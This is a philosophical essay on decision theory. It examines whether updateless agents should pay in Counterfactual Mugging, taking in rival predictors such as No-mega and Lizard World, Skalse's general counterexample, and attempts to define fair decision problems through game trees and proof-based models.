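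The scheme is awkward for anyone who defends EDT by pointing to the wealth of one-boxers, but less so for defenders of UDT. Yesterday's choice came from the same policy as today's, so an updateless agent would compare $1,011 a day for always taking both boxes with $199 for always taking one. She would take both and get as rich as the CDT agent. Schwarz's pensioner therefore gives no reason to think UDT is wrong about Omega.

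His point about unequal options is more general, and Elga (2020), in *Newcomb University*, turns it into a short play. Professor Causey, a causal decision theorist, keeps putting his finger into special electrical outlets. Each outlet scans his brain as he approaches and predicts whether he will touch it. If it predicts that he will, it shocks him if he does and gives him a slightly worse shock if he doesn't. If it predicts that he won't, it plays a pleasant melody if he does and does nothing if he doesn't. Touching is better in both cases, so Causey touches every outlet. Their predictions are very accurate, and he always gets a shock, while visitors who don't touch the outlets never do.

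In a footnote, Elga suggests that a causal theorist could defend Causey by saying that all the outcomes typically available to him involve a shock, so there is no embarrassment in choosing the milder one. Elga adds that opponents could block this defence by defining "available outcome" differently, and he cites a definition Arif Ahmed proposed in 2018. The disagreement about Newcomb's problem has the same form. Two-boxers say they never had a chance at the million, while one-boxers say the two-boxers could have had it by taking one box.

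To avoid this dispute, a theorist would need a case in which the two agents clearly have the same opportunities and one still does worse. Ian Wells proposed one in 2019. It involves several decisions, predictions and coin tosses, and an EDT agent is guaranteed to end up poorer than a CDT agent. Isaacs and Levinstein object that the two agents face different decision problems because they have different beliefs about their own future actions. On this point, Isaacs and Levinstein also refer to a later paper by Ahmed.

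Opportunities are easier to compare in the mugging, because a payer and a refuser who have both seen tails have the same options and agree about the coin and Omega's rules. A defender of paying has to count opportunities from before the toss, when the agent could have had either policy. But Nesov's agent had no warning of the game, so she never had a chance to choose between them.

Elga's second scene is a reason for caution about all these intuitions. Professor Evidentia is about to shock a visitor with a stun gun, out of kindness. A device has predicted whether she will do so, and if it predicted that she wouldn't, it arranged for the visitor to receive twenty shocks the week before. Most people will think both professors are being ridiculous. Yet Elga argues that their situations are alike in every way that matters, and almost no decision theorist holds a view that condemns both. He suspects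 that we don't fully accept the set-ups when we imagine them, and that we half believe Causey's outlets are ordinary. Similar doubts could partly explain the reluctance to pay Omega, since a stranger who asks for $100 after a coin toss nobody saw is usually trying to cheat you.

### Judging theories by their results

Defenders of paying can use Greene's view to appeal to average winnings in a more principled way. He compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist who tests drugs by changing one thing and measuring what happens. A decision theorist can do this in a thought experiment, but she must first decide what to change. If she changes only the act in Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more. If she changes the agent's decision theory, the prediction changes with it, and theories that recommend one-boxing do better.

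He thinks we should test theories. If two agents have the same goals and abilities, and neither has false beliefs or bad luck, it would be odd for rationality to make one of them do worse. He doesn't count rewards or punishments for holding a particular theory, just as nobody would call a flu treatment ineffective because someone had poisoned the patients who took it. He accepts that a theorist who cares only about the effects of acts can reject his approach, but she must then admit that rational agents sometimes do worse.

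Greene also excludes cases in which the prediction was made before the agent was born, since the agent's decision theory could not have influenced it. This would exclude Procreation, a case from Schwarz's referee report. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, the man probably wouldn't exist. He would rather be miserable than not exist, so FDT recommends that he have children. A CDT agent in his position has none and is much happier. Greene's exclusion does not apply to the mugging, because Omega makes its prediction about someone who is already alive.

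Greene's method supports one-boxing even when the boxes are transparent, but its verdict on paying Omega depends on which coin tosses we include. An experimenter should control for anything that the agent's decision theory can't influence. The contents of box B depend on that theory, but the coin toss does not. Theories that recommend refusing do better if the experimenter fixes the coin at tails, as the agent believes it landed, while theories that recommend paying do better if she lets it vary.

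### What follows from the distinction

MacAskill thinks much of this dispute confuses a *criterion of rightness*, which specifies what makes an act right, with a *decision procedure*, a method for choosing. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but a player does better by following rules of thumb than by thinking only about checkmate. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that anyone would be pleased to learn that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because she will get more of what she wants. MacAskill replies that this is at most a reason to use FDT as a procedure, and that the best procedure depends on what the world is like and how much the daughter can compute.

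He would instead use CDT to assess acts and dispositions separately. Someone who did this in the mugging could say that it is good to be the sort of person who pays, but that paying after tails is still irrational. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026), a post defending FDT, takes a similar view. He thinks CDT gives the rational act in a particular situation, while FDT gives the rational algorithm across all situations.

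This position is consistent, so payers' higher average winnings do not by themselves show that paying is rational. A defender needs another premise, such as the philosopher David Gauthier's claim that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it. But Gauthier later weakened this claim. According to Greene, he came to hold that an agent should follow a plan only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never committed to it. An agent who finds both transparent boxes full passes this test when she leaves the $1,000 behind, because without that plan she would probably have found box B empty. But an agent who pays Omega after tails fails it, because she would have $100 more if she had never been disposed to pay.

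Separating acts from dispositions doesn't show that paying is irrational unless critics also assume that we should judge an act only by the outcomes still possible when the agent chooses. Defenders of UDT deny this, but the assumption has wider support here than the one behind two-boxing. Even evidential decision theorists, who reject two-boxing, agree with causal theorists that the agent should refuse once she has seen tails. Still, assessing dispositions separately, as MacAskill suggests, does not remove CDT's dynamic inconsistency. By CDT's standards, an agent who hears about the game before the toss should bind herself to pay if the coin lands tails, even though paying will be irrational once it does.

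## The objection from predictors that reward the opposite

The advice that a forewarned agent should bind herself to pay assumes that Omega is the only predictor interested in what she would do. But another predictor could just as well reward people who would refuse to pay Omega, and an agent who binds herself to pay would give up that reward.

This objection goes back to the 2009 thread under Nesov's post. In *The counterfactual anti-mugging*, a commenter named Caspian introduced a second predictor, No-mega, who is as trustworthy as Omega. No-mega describes Omega's game to the agent and predicts what she would have done if Omega had asked her for $100 and she had never met No-mega. Without asking her any questions or offering her any choices, No-mega gives her $10,000 if she would have refused and nothing if she would have paid.

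Caspian explained that a being who rewards one disposition is as easy to imagine as a being who rewards the other, so the better commitment depends on which of them a person expects to meet. Caspian expected to meet neither, but could not rule out fallible human versions of either, and so made no commitment. Declining to commit does not avoid the problem, because, as a commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* pointed out, No-mega also gives nothing to someone who never committed but would have paid when asked.

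### A box with two predictors

Caspian also turned the objection into a problem with a definite answer. An agent has a magic box labelled with a number *p*. When she opens it, No-mega comes out with probability *p*. Otherwise Omega comes out, tosses a fair coin and plays the usual game. She can commit herself before opening the box.

Handing money to No-mega would serve no purpose, so she has two policies to compare:

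- Paying Omega on tails: (1 − *p*) × $4,950
- Refusing Omega on tails: *p* × $10,000

Paying is the better policy when 4,950(1 − *p*) is greater than 10,000*p*, which means when *p* is below 4,950/14,950, or about 0.331.

| Probability of No-mega | Expected value of paying | Expected value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4,950 | $0 |
| 0.2 | $3,960 | $2,000 |
| about 0.331 | $3,311 | $3,311 |
| 0.5 | $2,475 | $5,000 |

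A later commenter in the thread did the same calculation and got 9/29, or about 0.310. The method was right, but the commenter entered the payoffs in thousands as 10 and −1, which turns the $100 loss into a $1,000 loss. The error matters only if an agent's box shows a number between 0.310 and 0.331.

If Omega and No-mega are equally likely, refusing earns about twice as much on average as paying, because No-mega gives $10,000 to every refuser it meets, while Omega gives a payer the same amount only on heads and takes $100 from her on tails. Paying is therefore the better policy only if Omega is more than about twice as likely as No-mega.

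None of this is a counterexample to UDT. An updateless agent who can read the number calculates which policy has the higher expected payoff and adopts it. If the number is 0.5, she refuses to pay Omega on tails, as do CDT and EDT agents. Their choices differ only when the number is below 0.331. She then pays on tails, while CDT and EDT agents who made no commitment keep their $100.

Even with a low number on the box, a payer will sometimes meet No-mega and hear that she has just missed $10,000. She may wish she were the kind of person who refuses. Another commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* reversed Omega's amounts to show why such a wish proves little. Suppose Omega tells someone that it would have given her $100, but only if she would have handed over $10,000 had the coin landed the other way. She will wish she had been willing, because she would now be $100 richer at no cost. But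 the gamble has an expected value of −$4,950, so she would have been right to turn it down in advance. How good a disposition is depends on how often each situation comes up, as well as on which disposition the agent would like to have had once she is in one of them.

Yudkowsky replied to Caspian that he would get the $10,000 only if No-mega asked what he would do *knowing about* No-mega, not what he would do in ignorance of it. Someone who has heard only of Omega cannot allow for a second predictor, so it is hard to blame her decision theory for not doing so. In the box, the agent knows about both predictors before anything happens, so No-mega is predicting the behaviour of someone who could have taken it into account.

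Another commenter agreed that UDT does well against No-mega when the agent knows about it, but felt that the example was still somehow cheating, though they could not formally say why. They thought the mugging illustrates a general need to let decisions depend on what would have happened in other circumstances, not how to behave around superintelligent beings, so the case for UDT should not depend on which predictors exist.

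### Whether there is ever a time to become a payer

Most people have no box with a number on it, and a critic on LessWrong argued in 2012 that an agent without one never has a good reason to become someone who pays. Suppose Omega will make its request tomorrow, but the agent knows nothing about it today. As far as she can tell, the mugging is no more likely than its inverse, in which a predictor rewards people who would refuse to pay in the mugging. Being willing to pay is as likely to lose her a reward as to win her one, so the values cancel and she has no reason to become willing. Tomorrow, Omega tells her that the coin landed tails. Paying would then cost her money and bring her nothing, so she still has no reason to become willing.

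The values cancel exactly only if the inverse is worth $4,950 to refusers, the same as the mugging is worth to payers. Caspian's No-mega is worth $10,000 to refusers. Even if it paid out only when a coin landed heads, it would be worth $5,000, and refusing would be ahead by $25 if the two predictors were equally likely to appear. Any of these results is enough for a critic, who only has to show that paying is not the better policy.

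Nesov calculated the $4,950 for an agent who knows about Omega's game but not how the coin landed, a state of belief that the critic's argument leaves out.

| What the agent knows | Advantage of paying over refusing | Does Nesov's agent ever have these beliefs? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about any predictor | $0, if the mugging and its inverse cancel | yes, before Omega arrives |
| Omega's game, but not the result of the toss | $4,950 | no |
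| Omega's game, and that the coin landed tails | −$100 | yes, from then on |

Nesov's agent goes straight from the first row to the third, because Omega explains the game and reports the result in the same visit. So the critic is right that the agent never has beliefs that make paying look like a good idea. A defender of paying has to explain why beliefs the agent never had should guide her.

A defender in the 2012 exchange thought the agent needed no foresight. If she makes it a rule to be the sort of person who does whatever has positive expected value, she will pay in the mugging and refuse in the inverse. The critic replied that this misreads the inverse, which doesn't call for a separate response. Its predictor looks at what she would do in the *mugging*, so she cannot satisfy both predictors by treating them differently.

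The critic added a deliberately silly example in which Omega tells a woman that it had decided to steal all her money if she pressed the S key between ten and eleven on a Sunday morning, and that she has just done so. Nobody should change their typing habits to guard against this, because a predictor could just as well have decided to rob people who did not press the key. The critic thought that being willing to pay Omega before one has any evidence of Omega makes no more sense than avoiding the letter S.

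### Whether a decision problem has to offer a choice

The defender agreed that nobody could sensibly guard against the keystroke thief, but was not sure that the example counted as a decision problem. The critic accepted that the inverted mugging was not exactly a decision problem either, because the agent has nothing to decide once it arises. That seems like a good reason to leave No-mega out of the discussion, since a test of decision theories should presumably contain a decision, and No-mega only makes a prediction and then pays or doesn't pay.

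But an agent who gets heads in Counterfactual Mugging has nothing to decide either. For her, Omega's visit differs from No-mega's only in rewarding the opposite response. If the lack of a choice rules out No-mega, it also rules out the heads case of Nesov's problem, which includes all the money that makes paying attractive.

Nesov's defenders can reply that the heads case is linked to the tails case, where the agent does make a choice. But the box links No-mega to Omega in the same way. When Omega comes out and the coin lands tails, the agent chooses whether to pay, and her policy for that situation also determines what she would have received if No-mega had come out. Requiring that payoffs in a fair problem not depend on how agents reason also fails to distinguish the two predictors, because No-mega gives the same reward to a miser who would refuse to pay as to a causal decision theorist.

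The keystroke example is different because the typist chose to press the key without knowing what depended on her choice. If someone had told her about Omega's plan on Saturday, she would have left the keyboard alone for an hour, and nobody would have found that puzzling. The agent with the box does know how her response to Omega affects her prospects with No-mega. Nesov's agent learns how the heads and tails branches are connected only after the coin has landed, but still before she has to choose.

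This criterion keeps No-mega in the problem with the box and gives a defender some reason to leave it out of Nesov's original problem, where nobody mentions it. It does not answer the 2012 critic, who thought the inverse mattered whether or not it offered a choice, so long as it affected the expected value of being a payer. The critic granted that paying would be the better policy if Omega only set problems whose results depended on how people would respond to those same problems. But Omega already sets people very arbitrary tasks, and the critic saw no reason to assume it would keep to this restriction. The dispute is then about how likely an agent should think predictors are when nobody has told her about them.

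### Paying Omega and nobody else

Nesov replied to Caspian that the agent commits to giving $100 only in the exact situation he described, not to giving it to anyone who asks. She can also make each decision as it comes up, without a commitment, provided she decides in a way she would have endorsed beforehand.

An agent can do as well as possible against both Omega and one kind of opposite predictor. Suppose an honest being asks for $100 on tails and would have given $10,000 on heads to people who would refuse *its own* request. The agent can pay Omega and refuse this being, because the two requests are different observations and her policy can assign a different act to each.

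Narrowing the policy to the situation that Nesov described does not help with No-mega, who makes no request. No-mega rewards people for refusing Omega in exactly that situation, so someone who follows the narrower policy still pays Omega there and misses the reward.

### Taking Omega's existence as given

A commenter in the thread argued that No-mega stops mattering once Omega has appeared, because the probability that Omega exists is then close to 1, while the probability that No-mega exists is still tiny. The commenter compared the mugging to a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, in which an eccentric billionaire offers people money for intending to drink a toxin. Nobody expects to meet such a billionaire, but people working on the puzzle assume he exists and consider how to respond to his offer.

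This would be natural for most decision theorists to say, but it is awkward for a defender of UDT. Seeing Omega is an observation, and an updateless agent is supposed to choose her policy using the probabilities she held before her observations. Another commenter made this complaint in the thread, and *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* turns it into a dilemma. If the agent updates on Omega's appearance, she needs a reason not to update on the result of the toss as well and keep her money. If she updates on neither, she should follow whichever policy was best before she had heard of Omega, and No-mega may have been just as likely then.

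No-mega's $10,000 counts in the calculation even though No-mega doesn't have to be near Omega and the two never come out of the box together. One participant in Caspian's thread overlooked this when trying to escape the dilemma, arguing that an agent's decision should depend mostly on Omega because she is far more likely to see Omega than to see Omega while No-mega is also watching. According to a confession in the same thread, the mistake was to assume that a response to Omega matters only in worlds where Omega exists. Defenders of paying can't rely on anything like that assumption, because their own argument requires the response to Omega's request to matter in a branch where Omega never makes it.

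Omega would have to convince an updateless agent that No-mega was unlikely from the start, under her prior. Proving that No-mega does not exist would not be enough, because even if she accepted the proof, she would still give weight to the other worlds that her prior allowed, including those in which No-mega came instead.

A reply to *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* gives a better defense of the stipulation. Thought experiments test particular features of a decision theory, and the people who discuss them agree to ignore everything else, which is why Nesov made Omega perfectly trustworthy. If predictors that reward the opposite start to affect the answer, the sensible response is to change the thought experiment until they no longer do.

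This is reasonable, and without a similar agreement nobody could discuss Newcomb's problem either, because a critic could always add a predictor who pays $2,000,000 to two-boxers. But the agreement limits what the mugging can show. In a footnote to *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski explains that although the story says the coin has landed tails, theorists get an answer from UDT by constructing a prior that puts the coin back to 50–50 and leaves Omega in place. Given that prior, UDT recommends paying. Given a prior that also puts the probability of No-mega at one half, it recommends refusing. The usual claim that UDT pays is therefore about an agent whose prior contains Omega's game and no predictor that rewards refusing. CDT doesn't need a specially constructed prior after tails, because it recommends refusing however likely No-mega was.

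This difficulty affects Newcomb's problem with an opaque box much less. An EDT agent can take one box based on what she believes when she chooses, and predictors she has no reason to believe in hardly affect her calculation. In the mugging, where the benefit goes to another possible self, the claim that paying has a higher expected value "depends entirely on one's prior", according to *Two Types of Updatelessness*.

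### Whether a sensible prior favours Omega

Even if No-mega belongs in the agent's prior, a defender of paying can argue that a sensible prior gives it little weight. One reply to *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* makes this argument. Real agents presumably start from a broad prior, such as the universal prior, which gives more weight to hypotheses that shorter computer programs can describe. According to the reply, an updateless agent with this prior would pay because muggers are more likely to exist than anti-muggers.

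The reply does not explain why Omega is more likely than No-mega, but one can argue from simplicity. No-mega bases its payments on how people would respond to Omega, so a full description of No-mega has to include Omega's game and something more. Each extra bit halves No-mega's weight. With Caspian's payoffs, paying is the better policy as long as No-mega is less than 0.495 times as likely as Omega, so two extra bits are enough.

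But the argument works only if the two predictors offer similar prizes. A short program can output an enormous number, so a No-mega who offers a much larger prize need not be much more complicated than the original. The person who posed the dilemma was also unpersuaded. They thought nobody knows nearly enough to say which policy UDT would choose for a given prior, and saw this as a reason to doubt that the theory is useful.

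Other commenters tried to cancel No-mega with yet another predictor. One proposed MetaOmega, who gives people $10,000 if and only if No-mega would have given them nothing. In other words, MetaOmega rewards payers. If it is exactly as likely as No-mega, payers and refusers get the same amount from the pair of them, and Omega's game tips the balance towards paying. (The same commenter added O-mega, who kills the families of everyone except followers of alphabetical decision theory. O-mega is easier to dismiss, because it responds to how people reason.)

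But the probabilities of No-mega and MetaOmega have to match very closely. Paying is the better policy only if 4,950 times the probability of Omega is greater than 10,000 times the amount by which No-mega's probability exceeds MetaOmega's. Suppose the agent's prior gives Omega a probability of one in a billion. If No-mega's probability exceeds MetaOmega's by even one in two billion, she should refuse.

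A defender could say that the agent should treat them as equally likely because she has no reason to think either of them more likely. But the 2012 critic used the same reasoning to cancel the mugging against its inverse. If all these predictors are equally likely, the best policy depends on how many of them the agent considers. Paying is best if she considers only Omega, refusing is best if she adds No-mega, and paying is best again if she also adds MetaOmega. She cannot use symmetry to decide which predictor to leave uncancelled.

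The argument resembles the many-gods reply to Pascal's wager, in which a god who punishes believers is as possible as one who rewards them. A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* rejected the comparison because Omega has told the agent what it will do and she knows it is honest, so she does not have to guess. This removes any doubt about how Omega behaves, but it does not determine how much weight an updateless agent's prior should have given to the predictors that did not appear.

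### Lizard World

Demski's essay describes a more elaborate case similar to No-mega. Suppose an agent's prior gives her an even chance of ending up on Earth or in Lizard World. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and they greatly reward anyone whose policy agrees with an updateful decision theory. They make an exception for their own offer, since rewarding people for what they would do on Earth is itself a kind of counterfactual mugging. Omega asks the agent for $100 on Earth, where she knows she is not in Lizard World. UDT still tells her to refuse if the lizards' reward is large enough, which for a single mugging means more than $4,950.

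Demski concludes that UDT accepts counterfactual muggings only if nothing else in the agent's prior interferes, and he considers this a large assumption. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what sort of world she is in, and a broad prior gives some weight to many strange worlds.

In the discussion of the essay, also titled *In Defense of Open Minded UDT*, a commenter doubted that only UDT has the problem. An ordinary Bayesian might start out nearly certain that a god who never otherwise intervenes will reward her after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. Demski replied that a UDT agent has this problem as well as the one about the lizards, and that the lizards are harder to deal with. The god might exist in the world the Bayesian lives in, so it makes sense for her to take it into account. An updateful agent can stop considering the lizards once she is sure that she is on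 Earth, but a UDT agent has to keep considering them.

Another commenter answered the Lizard World example as others had answered No-mega. For every Lizard World that rewards some behaviour, there may be an Anti-Lizard World that penalises it, and only an imbalance between them would affect what the agent does. Demski admitted he had overstated the problem, but he still did not expect everything to cancel. He thought an agent with a broad prior would often be influenced more by other possibilities than by what she knew about her own branch, unless someone had designed the prior to prevent this. A third suggestion was that an agent with limited computing power should use it on worlds that are more likely and easier to analyse than Lizard World.

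Demski also imagines an opponent who defends UDT by arguing that, by the agent's own prior, the lizards' reward was worth more than Omega's, so she has a good reason to refuse Omega and would be wrong to ignore it. He answers that a reason based on the prior isn't necessarily a good one. Theorists assume that the prior describes the situation correctly when they set up a decision problem, but an agent who starts with a broad prior has no such guarantee.

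As one remedy, Demski considers having the agent eventually act as if she had updated on each thing she has learned. She would then stop taking the lizards into account. But if Omega came back every week to ask for another $100 over the same coin toss, she would eventually stop paying Omega too. Demski does not insist on this remedy, and he leaves open whether any broad prior would let a UDT agent learn about the world normally and still pay when Omega asks.

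## Whether fairness can be defined exactly

Both sides have so far relied on an informal idea of fairness, on which a problem's payoffs may depend on what an agent does but not on how she reasons. An exact definition would have to exclude problems rigged against a particular theory, and defenders of paying would also want it to count Counterfactual Mugging as fair. Such a definition is hard to write because a problem can single out a theory even if its payoffs don't depend on anyone's reasoning.

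### Rigging a problem through behaviour alone

A participant in a 2013 LessWrong discussion gave an example. Suppose some theory does at least as well as every other theory in all fair problems, and call an agent who follows it BestDecisionAgent. A prejudiced Omega, which can simulate people but can't read their source code, lets them choose between $1 and a prize. The prize is $100 for anyone who acts differently from BestDecisionAgent in a simulated test of rationality, and $2 for anyone who acts the same. BestDecisionAgent takes the prize and gets $2, while an agent who acts differently in the test gets $100.

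Other participants objected that the test is a separate problem, and that payoffs should depend only on behaviour in the problem at hand. They added that an agent who behaves oddly enough to win the $100 will probably do badly in other games, so BestDecisionAgent might still earn the most over a lifetime.

Omega can meet the first objection by using the choice itself as the test. It simulates BestDecisionAgent choosing between $1 and the prize, then offers the same choice to a real agent. The prize is $100 if the simulation took the $1, and $2 if the simulation took the prize. If BestDecisionAgent takes the $1 with probability *p*, and the simulation and the real agent randomise independently, it expects −98*p*² + 97*p* + 2 dollars. A rival who always takes the prize expects 98*p* + 2 dollars.

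| Probability that BestDecisionAgent takes the $1 | BestDecisionAgent expects | A rival who takes the prize expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2 | $2 |
| 97/196, or about 0.495 | about $26 | $50.50 |
| 1 | $1 | $100 |

BestDecisionAgent earns the most by choosing almost at random, but the rival then earns nearly twice as much. If it always takes the prize, nobody beats it, but it gets only $2.

Yudkowsky and Soares noted the same difficulty in a footnote. In their example, someone has a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, while agents who follow CDT or EDT might win. They think it would be fairer to compare Fiona's result with that of a CDT agent in a game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of that agent. But they don't know a general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another.

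In 2012, a LessWrong contributor posted two more elaborate cases, both aimed at timeless decision theory. In one, Omega offers the two boxes from Newcomb's problem and explains that it has already simulated a timeless agent facing the same offer. It put $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent took only B, and left B empty if she took both. A real timeless agent realises that her choice will match the simulated agent's, so she takes only B and gets $1,000,000. A CDT agent can follow this reasoning, conclude that B is full, and take both boxes for $1,001,000. The case works with any amount up to $1,000,000 in box A, so the gap can be much larger than $1,000.

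In the other case, there are ten boxes and the agent may take one. Omega runs many simulations of a timeless agent and puts $1,000,000 in the box she is least likely to take, or the lowest-numbered such box if there is a tie. A timeless agent does best by picking at random, which creates a ten-way tie, puts the money in box 1 and gives her a 10 per cent chance of finding it. Any other agent can work this out and take box 1. With a thousand boxes, the timeless agent's chance falls to 0.1 per cent.

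In these cases, Omega has to simulate one fixed theory. If it instead simulated whoever was choosing between two boxes and put the money in the box the simulation didn't choose, it would disadvantage everyone equally, and anyone could get an even chance of the money by tossing a coin that Omega couldn't predict.

One commenter noticed that Omega, who never lies, would have to tell the simulated agent that it had already run a simulation, which would require an earlier simulation, and so on. The commenter suggested that Omega could instead say that either it has run the simulation or the listener is in it. This change doesn't help the timeless agent much, because a CDT agent still knows that she isn't a simulation of somebody with a different theory.

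Another commenter proposed adding a random bit to each timeless agent's code, so that about half of them would differ from the simulated agent and could exploit the difference. But agents who treat every small difference as a reason to choose independently may stop cooperating with others who reason almost exactly as they do. Such cooperation was one of the main attractions of timeless decision theory. Omega can also simulate the exact variant it wants to defeat.

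### Skalse's general counterexample

In *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, Skalse (2021) describes how to build a problem of this kind against any theory. Suppose that followers of a theory XDT are at least as well off as everyone else in every fair problem. In a problem called DP(XDT), an agent may take either a transparent box containing $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. Whoever set up the boxes left the opaque one empty if XDT permits taking it, and put $2,000 in it if XDT doesn't. The agent knows all of this.

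Assuming that a satisfactory theory always permits at least one act, there are three possibilities:

| XDT permits | The opaque box contains | An XDT agent gets | A rival can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000, from the opaque box |
| only the opaque box | nothing | nothing | $1,000, from the transparent box |
| either box | nothing | $1,000 or nothing | $1,000, from the transparent box |

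If XDT permits either box, a follower might happen to take the transparent box, and nobody would then do better, but XDT would not have ensured this. A theorist could add a clause to XDT that requires the right choice in DP(XDT), but that would make a new theory, and Skalse could apply the recipe to it. The recipe can also take account of an agent's prior, so it works against theories such as UDT whose advice depends on one.

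DP(XDT) is hard to dismiss as unfair. Whoever sets it up doesn't need to know which theory the agent follows, and every agent faces the same boxes. Causal theorists therefore can't use their reply to Newcomb's problem, that one-boxers do better only because they get better options. Setting up DP(XDT) also doesn't require predicting the agent. It only requires computing what XDT recommends, which must be possible if anyone is to use XDT.

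DP(XDT) is also hard to exclude by its payoffs. If XDT permits only the transparent box, the choice is between $1,000 and $2,000, and nobody would call that unfair if the amounts were written on the boxes. XDT's followers have trouble because the problem specifies the amounts in terms of their own theory's advice. A definition of fairness that considers only which act leads to which payoff will therefore count DP(XDT) as fair.

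Skalse considers two other responses. One is that XDT is right to recommend the transparent box even though a rival gets more, because XDT's followers get $1,000 if it does and nothing if it recommends the opaque box. This is plausible, but the rival who takes the opaque box doesn't seem to be making a mistake either. If neither is mistaken, what is rational in a given situation depends on which theory a person already follows, and Skalse doesn't see how that could make sense unless the two agents face different problems.

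The remaining response says exactly that. Skalse distinguishes three ways in which two decision situations can be equivalent:

- They are *physically* equivalent if they have the same states, acts, consequences and utilities.
- They are *experientially* equivalent if the agents observe the same things before choosing.
- They are *epistemically* equivalent if the agents assign the same probability to every proposition when they choose.

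An XDT agent and her rival are in physically and experientially equivalent situations. But if each knows which theory she follows, they have different beliefs about what is in the opaque box given that they take it. A theorist who requires epistemic equivalence can therefore say that they face different problems, and that XDT hasn't done worse than a rival on the same problem.

This saves XDT, but anyone who accepts it would usually have to stop defending one-boxing on the grounds that one-boxers end up richer. Suppose a CDT agent and an EDT agent both face Newcomb's problem and know their own theories. The CDT agent can predict that she will take both boxes and infer that B is probably empty, while the EDT agent can infer that B is probably full. They too are in different epistemic states, so the EDT agent's larger winnings don't show that she did better in the *same* problem. The comparison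 works only if they can't predict their own choices.

The requirement has an even odder effect on Counterfactual Mugging. A payer and a refuser who have both seen tails agree about the coin, the rules and what each act would cost them. But if each knows whether it would pay, they disagree about whether Omega would have given them $10,000 on heads, so they face different problems under Skalse's strict definition. Relaxing the definition to require agreement only about things that still affect the agents' money would make the two comparable again after tails. However, that comparison would leave out the heads branch, and the refuser would end up with $100 more than the payer.

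### Counterfactual Mugging as a game tree

Other theorists have tried to describe the fair problems directly. Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who posts as cousin_it, has proposed three classes of problem that are fair for UDT, which he regards as basically equivalent. The easiest to picture comes from game theory, and *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (cousin_it, 2014) uses it as a simplified model of the theory.

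An extensive-form game is a tree. At some points, or nodes, chance picks the next branch, and at others the player does. Each path ends in a payoff. An *information set* is a group of nodes that the player can't tell apart, so she must use the same rule at all of them. A strategy gives a rule for each information set, and a solution is a strategy with the highest expected payoff from the start of the game.

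To draw Counterfactual Mugging as a game of this kind, we can let Omega's prediction be a move by the player herself, since Omega's simulation of her will choose as she would. The tree begins with a coin toss and has one node after each result:

| Coin | Whose move comes next | Payoff if she pays | Payoff if she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, probability ½ | the agent as Omega simulates her | $10,000 | $0 |
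| Tails, probability ½ | the agent herself | −$100 | $0 |

Both versions of the agent hear that the coin landed tails, so both nodes go into one information set. If she pays with probability *q*, her expected payoff is ½ × *q* × $10,000 − ½ × *q* × $100 = $4,950*q*. This is highest when *q* is 1, so she should always pay.

The class also handles Fiona's copy. When Fiona plays, the copy's move is hers, but when a CDT agent plays, it is a fixed part of the environment. The two players would need different trees, so the original game is not one problem for all players. If we replace the copy of Fiona with a copy of whoever is playing, we get a single tree in which everyone does best by randomising evenly. This is the sort of translation Yudkowsky and Soares were looking for, at least for games simple enough to draw as trees. The same translation also works for the second version of the prejudiced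 Omega, where every player can then expect about $26.

The rule admits Omega and rejects some rigged predictors, as defenders of the mugging would want, though it also admits No-mega, whose prediction is just another node in the same information set. But the tree doesn't distinguish updateless theories from updateful ones, provided the agent cares about the money that the simulation's choice brings. Putting two nodes in one information set assumes that the player doesn't know which of them she has reached, and refusers deny this. If she doesn't know, paying is the better choice *even if she has updated on everything she knows*, as in Identical Rooms. According to *UDT as a Nash equilibrium*, ordinary expected utility maximisation is basically UDT restricted to one-player games in which the player never forgets anything, and this tree shows such a game.

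The theories disagree about an agent who is certain that she is the real person and that the coin landed tails. Her certainty puts the tails node in an information set of its own, so she makes no move on the heads path. In a standard tree, the payoff at the end of a path depends only on the moves along it, so the $10,000 can't depend on what she would have done after tails. The mugging therefore falls outside the class unless it is changed so that she is unsure where she is, and in that version paying is uncontroversial.

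A defender can answer that in UDT an information set groups the places where the agent's decision algorithm receives the same input, whatever she believes about where she is. This reading of the tree is coherent, but a critic doesn't have to accept it just because such trees are familiar in game theory.

### Programs and proofs

Slepnev's other two classes make the agent part of a program or a formula, so that nobody has to mark the agent's moves by hand. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, he writes the whole universe as a computer program that contains the agent as a subprogram. The agent knows the code of both. She can also consult a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop, and she uses it to find out what a chosen system of mathematics can prove. She decides as follows:

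1. If the system proves that she won't take some act, she takes it.
2. Otherwise, she looks for a proof, for each act, that taking it would lead to a particular payoff.
3. She takes the act with the highest payoff.

The odd first step protects her from a self-fulfilling proof. Anything follows from a false statement, so if she found a proof that she wouldn't take only box B in Newcomb's problem, she could also prove that taking only B would bring her nothing. She would then take both boxes, which would make the original proof correct. An agent who always responds to such a proof by taking the action it rules out will never find one, as long as the system proves only true statements.

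In Newcomb's problem, the system can prove from the universe's code alone that taking only B brings $1,000,000 and taking both brings $1,000. It can't prove any other payoff for either act, because proving two different payoffs for one act would prove that the agent won't take it. The agent therefore takes only B. If she can't find a provable payoff for some act, her instructions are to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair". In this model, a universe is fair if every act has a provable payoff.

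Counterfactual Mugging can satisfy this condition in two ways, which lead to opposite choices. If the programmer defines the payoff as an average over heads and tails, the system proves that paying is worth $4,950 and refusing is worth $0, and the agent pays. But Nesov stipulated a deterministic coin. If the program computes how the coin lands and the system can prove that the result is tails, it can also prove that paying yields −$100 and refusing yields $0, so the same agent refuses. Both programs are fair by this standard, so the standard can't determine which of them represents the mugging correctly.

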